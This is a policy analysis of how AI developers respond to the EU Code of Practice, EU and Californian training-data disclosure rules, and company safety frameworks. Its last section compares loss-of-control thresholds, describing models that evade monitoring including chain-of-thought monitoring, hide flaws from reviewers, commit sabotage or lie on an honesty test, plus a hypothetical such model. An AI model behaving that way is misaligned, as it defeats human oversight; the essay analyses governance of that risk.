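Signing the Code doesn't change a company's duties under the Act, but it affects how the company can show that it meets them. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls adherence to the Code a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" and says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign a chapter, as xAI did not with two, loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

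The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A formal presumption of conformity will come only with harmonised European technical standards, and the Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until those exist. The copyright chapter (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) adds that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still lose a copyright lawsuit.

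The Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor when setting fines, so a company that signed the Code and did nothing would have no claim to this. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the first signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This probably gives them some influence over how its vaguer terms are interpreted.

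A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives one example of how to do this, a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Meta may therefore end up measuring itself against the Code it rejected. The Commission also warns that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The guidelines direct companies to file their reports through a confidential portal, so outsiders can't tell what Meta has told the AI Office.

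The European Commission was lenient with signatories for the first year. It said on a question-and-answer page that it would not treat a company as having broken its commitments if it hadn't implemented all of them immediately after signing. It would assume good faith and help the company comply. Because the Commission also couldn't fine anyone yet, a company that signed that year was closer to stating its intent than describing its current practice. Signatories may also withdraw at any time.

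### Meta's objections

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also said the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that want to build on it. In the reported parts of his statement, he doesn't specify which measures he meant.

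The Commission answers the claim about scope in general terms, without mentioning Meta. It says the Code "does not impose obligations" and neither creates new ones nor extends those in the Act. This is legally correct, because nobody has to sign. But Kaplan was complaining about the Code's contents, and several of its measures have no counterpart in the wording of Articles 53 and 55.

| Topic | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Code of Practice |
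| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | Independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Future development | Not mentioned | The Model Report describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
| Company culture | Not mentioned | The company promotes a "healthy risk culture"; staff surveys are one suggested indicator |
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
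| Infringing outputs | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright |
| Complaints | Not mentioned | A contact point and a complaints procedure for rights holders |

Outside evaluation is probably the best example for Meta's claim that the code goes beyond the Act. When the first draft proposed it, the news site The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for external audits of this kind. The drafters still kept a version of it, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed as an answer to longstanding concerns. CSET, the Georgetown University research center, says the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", but that is a different claim from Meta's, since a law can require more than an industry already does.

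Most of the other rows look more like ways of carrying out existing duties than new ones. The incident deadlines, for instance, set specific time limits for "without undue delay". A regulator could also argue that a company can't manage systemic risks if its staff are afraid to raise them. The six-month development plan is harder to derive from the Act, because it concerns models that don't exist yet. Kaplan had a point about some measures, but "far beyond" is an overstatement.

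The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign leaves Meta with the Act itself, which is shorter and vaguer than the Code. The Code does leave room for interpretation. Signatories will often have to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter defines as going beyond best practice, and they agree to interpret every measure in light of the chapter's purpose. Refusing does avoid a detailed set of promises that the AI Office can check one by one. A company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing on those grounds, but that concern is more about legal exposure than uncertainty.

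Meta could also have signed only the chapters it could accept, and the Commission had said so before Meta refused, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Objections to particular safety or copyright measures wouldn't explain why Meta also turned down the Transparency chapter, which is mostly a documentation form. Kaplan's remark that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" suggests a broader objection to the EU's approach.

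Meta did endorse outside scrutiny in September 2026, when it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that centers on independent audits and internal controls. Meta may have changed its mind in the intervening fourteen months. It may also find audits easier to accept in a pledge that is only morally binding than in a document that a regulator that can fine it will use to judge it.

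### xAI's objection to the copyright chapter

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025. It said that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It named no particular requirement, so its reason for declining the Transparency chapter is unclear beyond the general point about innovation.

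The charge of over-reach fits some copyright measures better than others. The Code's commitment to obey robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website, is close to Article 53's wording on opt-outs. The measures on outputs and complaints go further, though a duty to have a policy on copyright law could reasonably cover outputs that infringe copyright. The drafters had also already softened the copyright measures. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that they replaced a measure aimed at what a model memorises with one on safeguards against infringing outputs in the final text.

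xAI now describes practices that resemble parts of the chapter it declined. Its first summary for Grok 4.5, dated 8 July 2026, said only that it respected opt-out signals, with users of the social network X as the example. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), an update from 12 August under the company's new name, adds that it respects instructions on websites not to train on their content. It also says the company uses a US government list of piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude.

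These are looser than the Code's versions. The Code names robots.txt and requires signatories to exclude sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. xAI's summary names no protocol and relies on an American list that xAI need not follow. Still, xAI differs less from a signatory on these points than its July 2025 statement suggests. It doesn't explain the fuller wording, which had already appeared in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) on 29 July, four days before the Commission gained the power to fine.

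xAI resisted disclosure more strongly in California, where in January 2026 it was challenging AB 2013, the state's training-data law, in court. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains the company's arguments that even a high-level summary would destroy valuable trade secrets, and that the law compels speech and is too vague. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries under the same law. Six months later, xAI filled in the EU's form, which covers much of the same information.

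This isn't necessarily inconsistent. xAI's main arguments rest on the US Constitution, so they can't be used against the AI Act, and the European template addresses part of the complaint about vagueness by specifying what companies should fill in. But anyone who had predicted xAI's conduct in Europe from its position in California would have been wrong.

### Companies that had doubts and signed

Google's public complaint overlapped with Meta's, but Google signed all three chapters. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says that the final text is closer to Europe's economic goals than earlier drafts, but that the company remains concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at first said only that the company would likely sign, and it later did. The US government also criticized the Code and accused the Commission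 of forcing American companies to accept it.

Google and Meta both worried about the code's effect on innovation, but Google signed and Meta refused. Perhaps Google valued easier supervision more than Meta did, or was less bothered by the detailed commitments. Their public statements aren't specific enough to tell.

### What a signature is evidence of

Several non-signatories have published the training-data summary that the Act requires. Maynard's comparison includes summaries from Meta, for its model Muse Spark, and from Hugging Face, Swiss AI and SpeakLeash, none of which is on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta answered all six questions about where its data came from, while Google, a full signatory, answered three for Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard couldn't find a summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but notes that Moonshot must publish one only if it placed the model on the EU market.

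Meta and xAI deserve little credit for publishing their summaries, which the law requires. The summaries do show that refusing the Code did not mean refusing to comply with the Act, and that signing it doesn't guarantee more complete answers on a form that everyone has to fill in.

Mistral is the clearest case of a signatory with a poor public record on safety. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which grades companies on their safety practices. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its index doesn't measure legal compliance. The Code also requires companies to publish so little that one could follow it closely and still look bad to outsiders. Still, the index gives little support for treating Mistral's signature as a sign that it was among the more careful developers.

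In November 2026 Mistral also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, a pledge that includes shutdown mechanisms for AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge is weak. The Code requires more, because signatories agree to give the AI Office specific documents by specific dates. If Mistral or any other signatory of the Code has a model with systemic risk, its signature is a reason to expect that the AI Office has its unredacted safety framework and Model Report, but not that either document is good.

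xAI's choice of chapter may be more informative than a full signature. If cost had driven the decision, xAI should have avoided the safety chapter, which takes the most work. It signed that one and turned down the documentation form and the copyright measures. This fits the commercial explanation, because xAI trains on large amounts of scraped data and commitments about copyright could expose it to complaints from rights holders. It also fits xAI's own account, that it cares about safety and thinks the copyright rules are wrong.

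Among the large Western developers, one refused to sign the Code and one signed only part of it, which is too few cases to show how signing affects a company's behavior. The most useful comparison would be between Meta's report on how it complies and a signatory's Model Report, but only the AI Office can currently make it.

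## Training-data summaries: one form, different answers

Every developer fills in the same EU form for its training-data summary, but the answers differ. Some large developers name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and others don't. They also give different answers to the same yes-or-no questions when their practices look similar. None of them provides the list of crawled websites that the form requires. Several small developers have filled in the form much more fully than any of the largest companies.

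### What the form requires

The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers first enter their name, the model's name and the date it reached the EU market, then tick one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These bands no longer distinguish much between models. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a small open model, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro are both in the top band.

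The main part of the form covers the sources of the data under six headings:

- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data it used of that type.
- **Private datasets.** For data licensed from rights holders, the developer gives only a yes or no and the type of content. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
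- **Crawled data.** The developer gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates of collection, the kinds of site and the most relevant domain names.
- **User data.** The developer says whether it trained on interactions with the model or data from its other products, and which products.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer names any models on the market whose output it trained on.
- **Other sources.** These include books the developer scanned and data it paid people to write.

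The request for domain names is the most demanding. The developer must list the top 10 percent of all domains by the amount of content taken, in the form "example.com". A company that crawled 5 million domains would have to list 500,000, which is why the Commission suggests a downloadable file. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

In the last part of the form, the developer describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and what it did to remove illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. A general description of the removal measures is enough. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data.

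### How researchers grade the answers

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the form down into 242 checks, each testing one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension determine the usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the answers. The grader scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights it by importance. The averages are then converted to letter grades from A+ to F.

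Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades online. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic a C for transparency (56 percent) and a D+ for usefulness (49 percent). Anthropic scored 90 percent for transparency about how it processed its data but 36 percent for its public datasets, where it identified only Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Its section on crawled data scored 65 percent for transparency and 24 percent for usefulness, because it described its crawler adequately but not what the crawler had collected.

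These grades don't measure legal compliance. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory to reward extra disclosure, so a developer can lose points for omitting something the law doesn't require. They also can't check the answers against the training data. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and another reviewed the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but that is weak evidence that two people scoring separately would have agreed.

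The method also favors developers with simple data, because the graders skip questions that don't apply. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed images, and the form has few questions about those. But this doesn't explain the whole gap between small and large developers. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, used a crawler for its Bielik model, but Blankvoort and colleagues still gave its crawled-data section 84 percent for transparency. Anthropic's 65 percent is well below that, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives Mistral 40 percent.

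### The grades in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which the Lab had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that the Lab thought needed a summary but for which the Lab couldn't find one. The table gives the results for seven large developers and two small ones.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
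| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C and C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+, with one D | C to F | 1 |
| Pleias | 2 | A and A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |

The large developers' grades are close together, and the differences between them matter less than their distance from the top. OpenAI got a C+ for GPT-5.5, or 68 percent, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*. The Swiss AI Initiative's first summary scored 93 percent. A large company can do better than a C+, as the chipmaker NVIDIA did with its Nemotron models, which got a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. DeepSeek and the image company Midjourney got lower grades than nearly all the summaries from the seven large developers.

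The list of missing summaries is less reliable than the grades. The Lab calls it preliminary, and it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even though Google says its Gemini summary covers that model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, is on neither this list nor the list of summaries found. Grok 4.3, which xAI names as one of its general-purpose models, is also absent from both.

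All 13 companies with missing summaries have signed the Code. This probably reflects where the Lab looked, because Alibaba and Moonshot, which haven't signed, appear on neither list. So the zeros for Meta and xAI aren't good evidence that those companies have published everything they should.

### Where the large developers differ

Most of the seven publish a summary for each model or closely related group of models. Google instead covers a whole family in one document. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) applies to Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven later models, including an image generator, and gives one market date for all of them. The Commission allows a shared summary only if the separate summaries would be identical. Otherwise, each later model needs a short summary of the data added for it. It seems unlikely that an image generator had exactly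 the same training data as the general model it was built from. Google also uses nearly the same text for a different family, Gemma 4.

The companies also post their summaries in different places. The Commission wants them clearly visible on the developer's website and available wherever people can get the model. OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page about the AI Act, and Mistral puts them in an "AI governance hub". In the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the graders complain that they found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only by accident. Microsoft posted its document for Phi-4 with the model on the download site Hugging Face. But it used the title "Data Summary" and changed many of the questions, so Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft meant it as the legal document.

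Developers gave different answers even to the yes-or-no questions. Two of these are whether the developer trained on interactions with "the AI model" and whether it trained on user data from its other products. Anthropic, Meta and xAI answer yes to both. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no to the first and yes to the second, citing ChatGPT as an example of those other products. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the same answers and then says the model was trained on "user interaction data".

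OpenAI and Mistral may take "the AI model" to mean the new model, which had no users during training. That reading is reasonable, but someone who looked only at the first answer would think that Anthropic trains on conversations and OpenAI doesn't.

OpenAI and Mistral also avoid saying directly whether they have licensing agreements with rights holders. The form offers yes and no, but each company added a third option, "Other". OpenAI then describes "broad partnerships" and Mistral describes "data access agreements". Anthropic, Meta and xAI answer yes. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral explains its choice, but a company may not want to call an agreement a license if it maintains that training on copyrighted work doesn't need one.

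Companies differ in how they identify their crawlers. OpenAI names GPTBot, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names ClaudeBot. Google and Meta link to pages about their crawlers. Mistral says it used crawlers but enters "NA" for their names. It documents a crawler called MistralAI-User but says this crawler doesn't collect training data. Site owners therefore can't block Mistral's training crawlers by name.

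OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral name Common Crawl among their public datasets but don't specify the version, so nobody can work out which pages they used. Google lists only sectors such as education and government. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes "a mix" of public, licensed and Meta's own data, including posts from Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Mistral name the models that produced their synthetic data, while Anthropic gives only general types such as "large language models". xAI left the field on smaller public datasets blank in the first version of its Grok 4.5 summary and filled it in five weeks later.

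The Commission asks developers what measures they took against illegal content, but several say only what those measures might include. OpenAI says that its measures "may include" automated filtering and classifiers, and Google says that its filtering "may involve" removing harmful material. The graders found similar wording in Microsoft's answer. Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI state that they took measures, though Meta gives almost no detail. The graders wrongly criticize xAI for describing no relevant measures. xAI lists filtering, keyword rules and classifiers, although it doesn't mention child sexual abuse material specifically.

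Some answers are so similar that one company probably copied another, or both used the same draft. OpenAI and xAI describe their data in the same vague words: "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". This fits Edelman's prediction that companies' legal documents grow more alike.

### The list of websites that nobody provides

The domain-name field is the clearest test of whether a fixed form produces specific answers, because the Commission specifies what to list, how to write each entry and how many entries to include.

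| Developer and model | Answer to the request for a list of domains |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Kinds of site, such as research and patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Kinds of site, such as technical documentation and math sites, plus "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net" |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Public websites in the educational, government, legal and research sectors, plus links to pages about its crawlers |
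| Meta, Muse Spark | A pointer to its developer page about crawlers |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Says the domains "may comprise" several kinds of site, and names one, the social network X |
| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B | Kinds of site, such as general-knowledge websites, academic repositories and patent portals |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | No adequate answer; Blankvoort and colleagues scored the whole crawled-data section at zero |

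Anthropic's answer looks the most like a list of domains, but ".com" alone covers a huge number of websites. xAI first wrote that the main domains "include" certain kinds of site, in wording close to OpenAI's. In its second version, it also named a specific site, X, which belongs to the same corporate group, but replaced "include" with the less committal "may comprise".

These answers do little for the people the form is meant to help. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. The graders point out that Anthropic's summary contains nothing about which sites the company scraped, so it couldn't help either side of such a dispute.

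When the Lab reviewed 39 summaries in August 2026, it found that no developer, large or small, had identified the specific websites it crawled. Small developers got their better grades on other parts of the form. The omission may be a failure to comply, but it isn't a difference in compliance, because every developer made it.

### California's version has no form

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that the public can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law doesn't define how much detail is enough, and there is no template.

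OpenAI responded with a short narrative and Anthropic with a numbered list, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Neither named any dataset or source. Both said their data may include copyrighted material, and Anthropic added that it used a general-purpose web crawler. PYMNTS expected other developers to copy this approach. Meta uses similar language on a general page about its training data, where it says its datasets "may include" names and other personal details.

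OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more in Europe later that year, including the names of their crawlers and their use of Common Crawl. The European summaries cover newer models, so the comparison isn't exact. But the form probably made a difference, because an empty box for a crawler's name is easier to notice than a name left out of a paragraph. The form doesn't always lead developers to disclose, however, as the domain list shows.

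xAI's challenge to AB 2013 was still pending in late January 2026, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since. The law firm Goodwin suggested that some developers might wait for the outcome before deciding what to disclose. Despite its objections in California, xAI disclosed in Europe that it had trained Grok 4.6 on anonymized data from people's work in the coding tool Cursor. That is more specific about a source than anything PYMNTS found in the Californian statements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

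### Testing the developers' defense

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the European requirements. The Commission's notice gives them some support. It describes the domain list as being in "summarised narrative form", which could suggest that a paragraph is acceptable. The Act's preamble also says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed".

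But the field's instructions clearly require a list of domains, give an example entry and set the percentage the list must cover. The European Commission says that using the template is mandatory, and its notice allows flexibility only in specified sections. Developers have more freedom in how they describe types of content or the removal of illegal material. Confusion could hardly excuse omitting the list, though it could excuse organizing it poorly.

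Trade secrets are a better argument. According to a Goodwin analysis cited by PYMNTS, companies regard how they select and treat training data as core intellectual capital, and detailed disclosures could help competitors copy their methods. A list of the most heavily crawled sites might reveal which sources a company finds valuable.

The Commission took this into account when it designed the form. Developers don't have to disclose the proportions of their data, its exact size, the names of licensors or individual works. The Commission calls the result a "careful balancing exercise", and decided that rights holders' need to know the main domains outweighed the burden on developers. A company that disagrees with this decision is still not entitled to ignore the field.

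Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold a crawler's name or the use of Common Crawl when direct competitors publish both. For domains outside the required list, the Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site. This would keep the information out of public view. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral don't mention offering to do this in the summaries compared here.

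Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies should be able to fill in a form that small open-source teams have managed. The argument is persuasive for facts such as dataset names but less so for trade secrets, because a developer that already publishes its data loses nothing by describing it.

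The remaining defense is that models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. This excuses Microsoft's Phi-4, which was released in December 2024 and has the worst pair of grades in the Lab's table. Microsoft has also published summaries for older models, including Phi-1, well before the deadline.

The deadline doesn't excuse most of the other delays. Maynard thought companies without a summary were mostly relying on it, but one of his examples, Anthropic's Fable 5, came out after August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models without a proper summary. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the market in November 2025 and dated the first version of its summary 2 July 2026. The Commission says a summary is due by the day of release. By summer 2026, some companies were meeting this requirement.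 Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 the day the model came out, and OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before that model's release.

The 2027 deadline seems to leave a gap for new models built on old ones. Mistral built Ministral 3 3B from Mistral Small 3.1, which it released in March 2025. Under the Commission's notice, the summary for such a model needs to cover only the added data and link to the original model's summary, which isn't due until August 2027. Until then, a developer could lawfully release a new model without disclosing most of the data behind it.

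## Safety frameworks: how each company defines unacceptable risk

SB 53 and, to a lesser extent, the Code of Practice leave companies to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The companies have mostly chosen the same dangers to guard against. They differ more in how clearly they define when a model becomes too dangerous, and in what they promise to do then. Anthropic and OpenAI have each split their commitments between a document written for regulators and an older company policy.

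### The parts of a framework

A framework starts with a list of risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each risk, the company sets a threshold, usually something dangerous that a model might be able to do. It then tests whether the model can do it. If so, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection for the model's weights, and someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some frameworks also provide for outside review, and some cover models that only the company's staff use.

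METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 that companies had published by December 2025. All 12 described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Five, including xAI's, lacked a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a dangerous model can look safe if testers don't do this.

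The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with the Microsoft and xAI texts that METR described. Microsoft and xAI may have revised their frameworks since. Anthropic has two rows because it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53.

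| Company and text | Risks covered | Form of the thresholds | What follows when a model crosses one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Four thresholds, based on what a model can do or how people use it | Planned measures for each threshold, some of them specific |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Tiers of capability | A general approach to safeguards |
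| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | "Critical" levels, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Review before release, with a written safety case at critical levels |
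| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | Critical, high, and moderate or lower | Safeguards in place and validated before release |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy | Low, medium, high and critical, described in words | Conditions for halting release and development |
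| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | Mainly scores on benchmarks | Conditions for halting release, but not development |

The Code requires signatories to cover harmful manipulation, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to do so. Of the five companies here that signed the Code's safety chapter, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind list manipulation as a separate risk in their published frameworks. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI may cover it in the versions they send to the AI Office. Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI sets none because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The Code normally calls for measurable tiers for every risk, so Google DeepMind has published more of what the Code asks for on manipulation.

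Meta's framework may have a gap on nuclear and radiological weapons. SB 53 counts expert-level help with them as a catastrophic risk, but Meta lists only chemical and biological weapons. Meta also identifies other outcomes that need more research before it can set thresholds. If none of these is nuclear or radiological, the framework may be incomplete under Californian law. OpenAI doesn't have a worked-out test for nuclear weapons either, but it explains that much of the relevant information is classified and that the physical obstacles to building a weapon are large.

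### Similar thresholds, different baselines

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons look alike. OpenAI's second tier covers a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic relevant training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's first threshold and Microsoft's "high" level describe much the same person. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree.

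However, to decide whether a model helps such a person, a company has to compare it with what the person could have used instead. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes a new model seem to add less, so the same test results could put a model over one company's threshold and under another's.

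For cyberattacks, the companies measure different things. OpenAI's second tier includes a model that can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A company could test the first by having a model attack well-defended practice networks. The second also requires an estimate of how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, and Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe". OpenAI, by contrast, says severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, the same figures as in SB 53.

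Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. METR listed cyber operations among the risks covered by version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026. Anthropic now covers cyberattacks in its compliance framework.

### Thresholds for loss of control

OpenAI defines loss of control to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. All six companies cover this risk or a similar one, and their thresholds for it differ more than their thresholds for weapons.

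A model reaches OpenAI's second tier when it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" under several kinds of testing. These include monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI's examples of evidence are that the model finishes complex software projects, hides flaws that survive expert review, and exploits gaps in monitoring when it has an incentive to. At the third tier, the model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

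OpenAI's framework doesn't require any particular safeguard when a model reaches either tier. The company chooses safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and doesn't release the model if that risk is above an acceptable level. It doesn't define "acceptable" for loss of control.

Google DeepMind sets a lower threshold. A model reaches its "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company therefore has to act even if its tests are inconclusive. But the required action is modest. Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought, only if it judges the risk unacceptable without them. It can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the harmful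 tendencies.

Google DeepMind's requirements become stricter once AI has substantially sped up AI development, or can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. The company then has to write a safety case, arguing why the risk is acceptable in a way that people outside the project could assess. It also recommends much tighter security for the model's weights, though it can accept weaker security if rivals' comparable models are no better protected.

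Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at a company that lets it train its successors but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions.

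Anthropic says that once a model crosses this threshold, the company's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, will describe the model's capabilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that the whole industry go further and make a "strong argument" that such systems won't carry out this kind of sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

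Meta added loss of control to its list of risks in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that Meta tests how models behave with more autonomy and whether the controls on them work. Under Meta's general rule, a model crosses a threshold if it "substantially" contributes to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Microsoft grades a related risk, advanced autonomy, from low to critical. It prefers verbal descriptions to numbers because they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young.

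xAI did use a number. Under its August 2025 framework, it could not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, as Gallagher describes. An outsider who knows the score can check this threshold, which isn't true of the others. But a model can be honest on a test and still be hard to control, and xAI soon decided that the limit didn't apply to one of its coding models. METR also quotes xAI's description of its thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which leaves room not to.

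Suppose a hypothetical model can finish a month-long software project alone. When researchers tell it to, it can hide a flaw from expert reviewers and get past several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its reasoning. It also lies on 30 percent of the questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

- At OpenAI it would probably be in the second tier. The company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it.
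- At Google DeepMind it would probably reach the stealth level, which would trigger periodic risk assessments.
- At Anthropic the result would depend on how much the company relied on the model and what it gave the model access to. If it crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to discuss it in a Risk Report.
- Under xAI's MASK limit the model could go out, because 30 percent is below 50.

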